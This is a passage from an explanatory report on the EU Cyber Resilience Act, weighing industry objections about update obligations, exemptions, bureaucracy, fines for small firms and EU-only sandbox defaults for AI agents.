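App developers and industry groups object to the cost. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes Ron Elemans, who calls the requirements "extremely heavy" and complains that the five years of free updates start again each time someone buys a particular version of an app. That seems too pessimistic, because the Commission's draft treats all downloaded copies of a version as released on the same day, no matter when customers buy them. A vendor can also limit its fixes to the latest version if customers can move to it without paying for the update or for new equipment. Elemans is still right that someone who sells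 a small app once, for a few euros, may have to support it for years without further income.

*Digital Fitness Check* (Dose, Halada and colleagues), a policy paper from Germany's main industry federation, calls for the EU to remove non-critical products from the Act altogether. That would reduce costs for makers of harmless products, but it would be risky for products that include agents. A text editor might have seemed non-critical until its vendor added an agent that could run commands and read saved passwords.

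CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime* objects more broadly that the Act is unworkable and too bureaucratic, and calls for a simpler successor that relies on existing standards. Box-ticking is a real danger because most vendors will assess their own products. A vendor could write a long risk assessment that describes approval fatigue, concludes that its prompts are adequate, and changes nothing. Catching such assessments will depend on how many inspectors understand agents well enough to disagree. A clear official standard, such as one that required network limits by default, would be easier to enforce but could lock in a method that soon becomes outdated.

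The maximum fines are also proportionally larger for small companies. A company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, three-quarters of its annual turnover, while the largest vendors risk 2.5% of theirs. Authorities have to consider a company's size when they set a fine, and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The paperwork is harder to scale down for small companies. Anthropic and Google can employ specialists to write risk assessments, whereas a three-person company building a competing agent may have to take an engineer off sandbox work to write them.

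Vendors may also make any changes only in the EU. Under the Commission's guidance, versions of a program with different configurations can count as separate products, so a company could sell an agent with the sandbox on by default in the EU and off by default elsewhere. Maintaining two defaults takes extra work, and developers in different countries often share projects and settings, so vendors have some reason to choose one. But a vendor that believes a sandbox drives customers away may decide the extra work is worth it.
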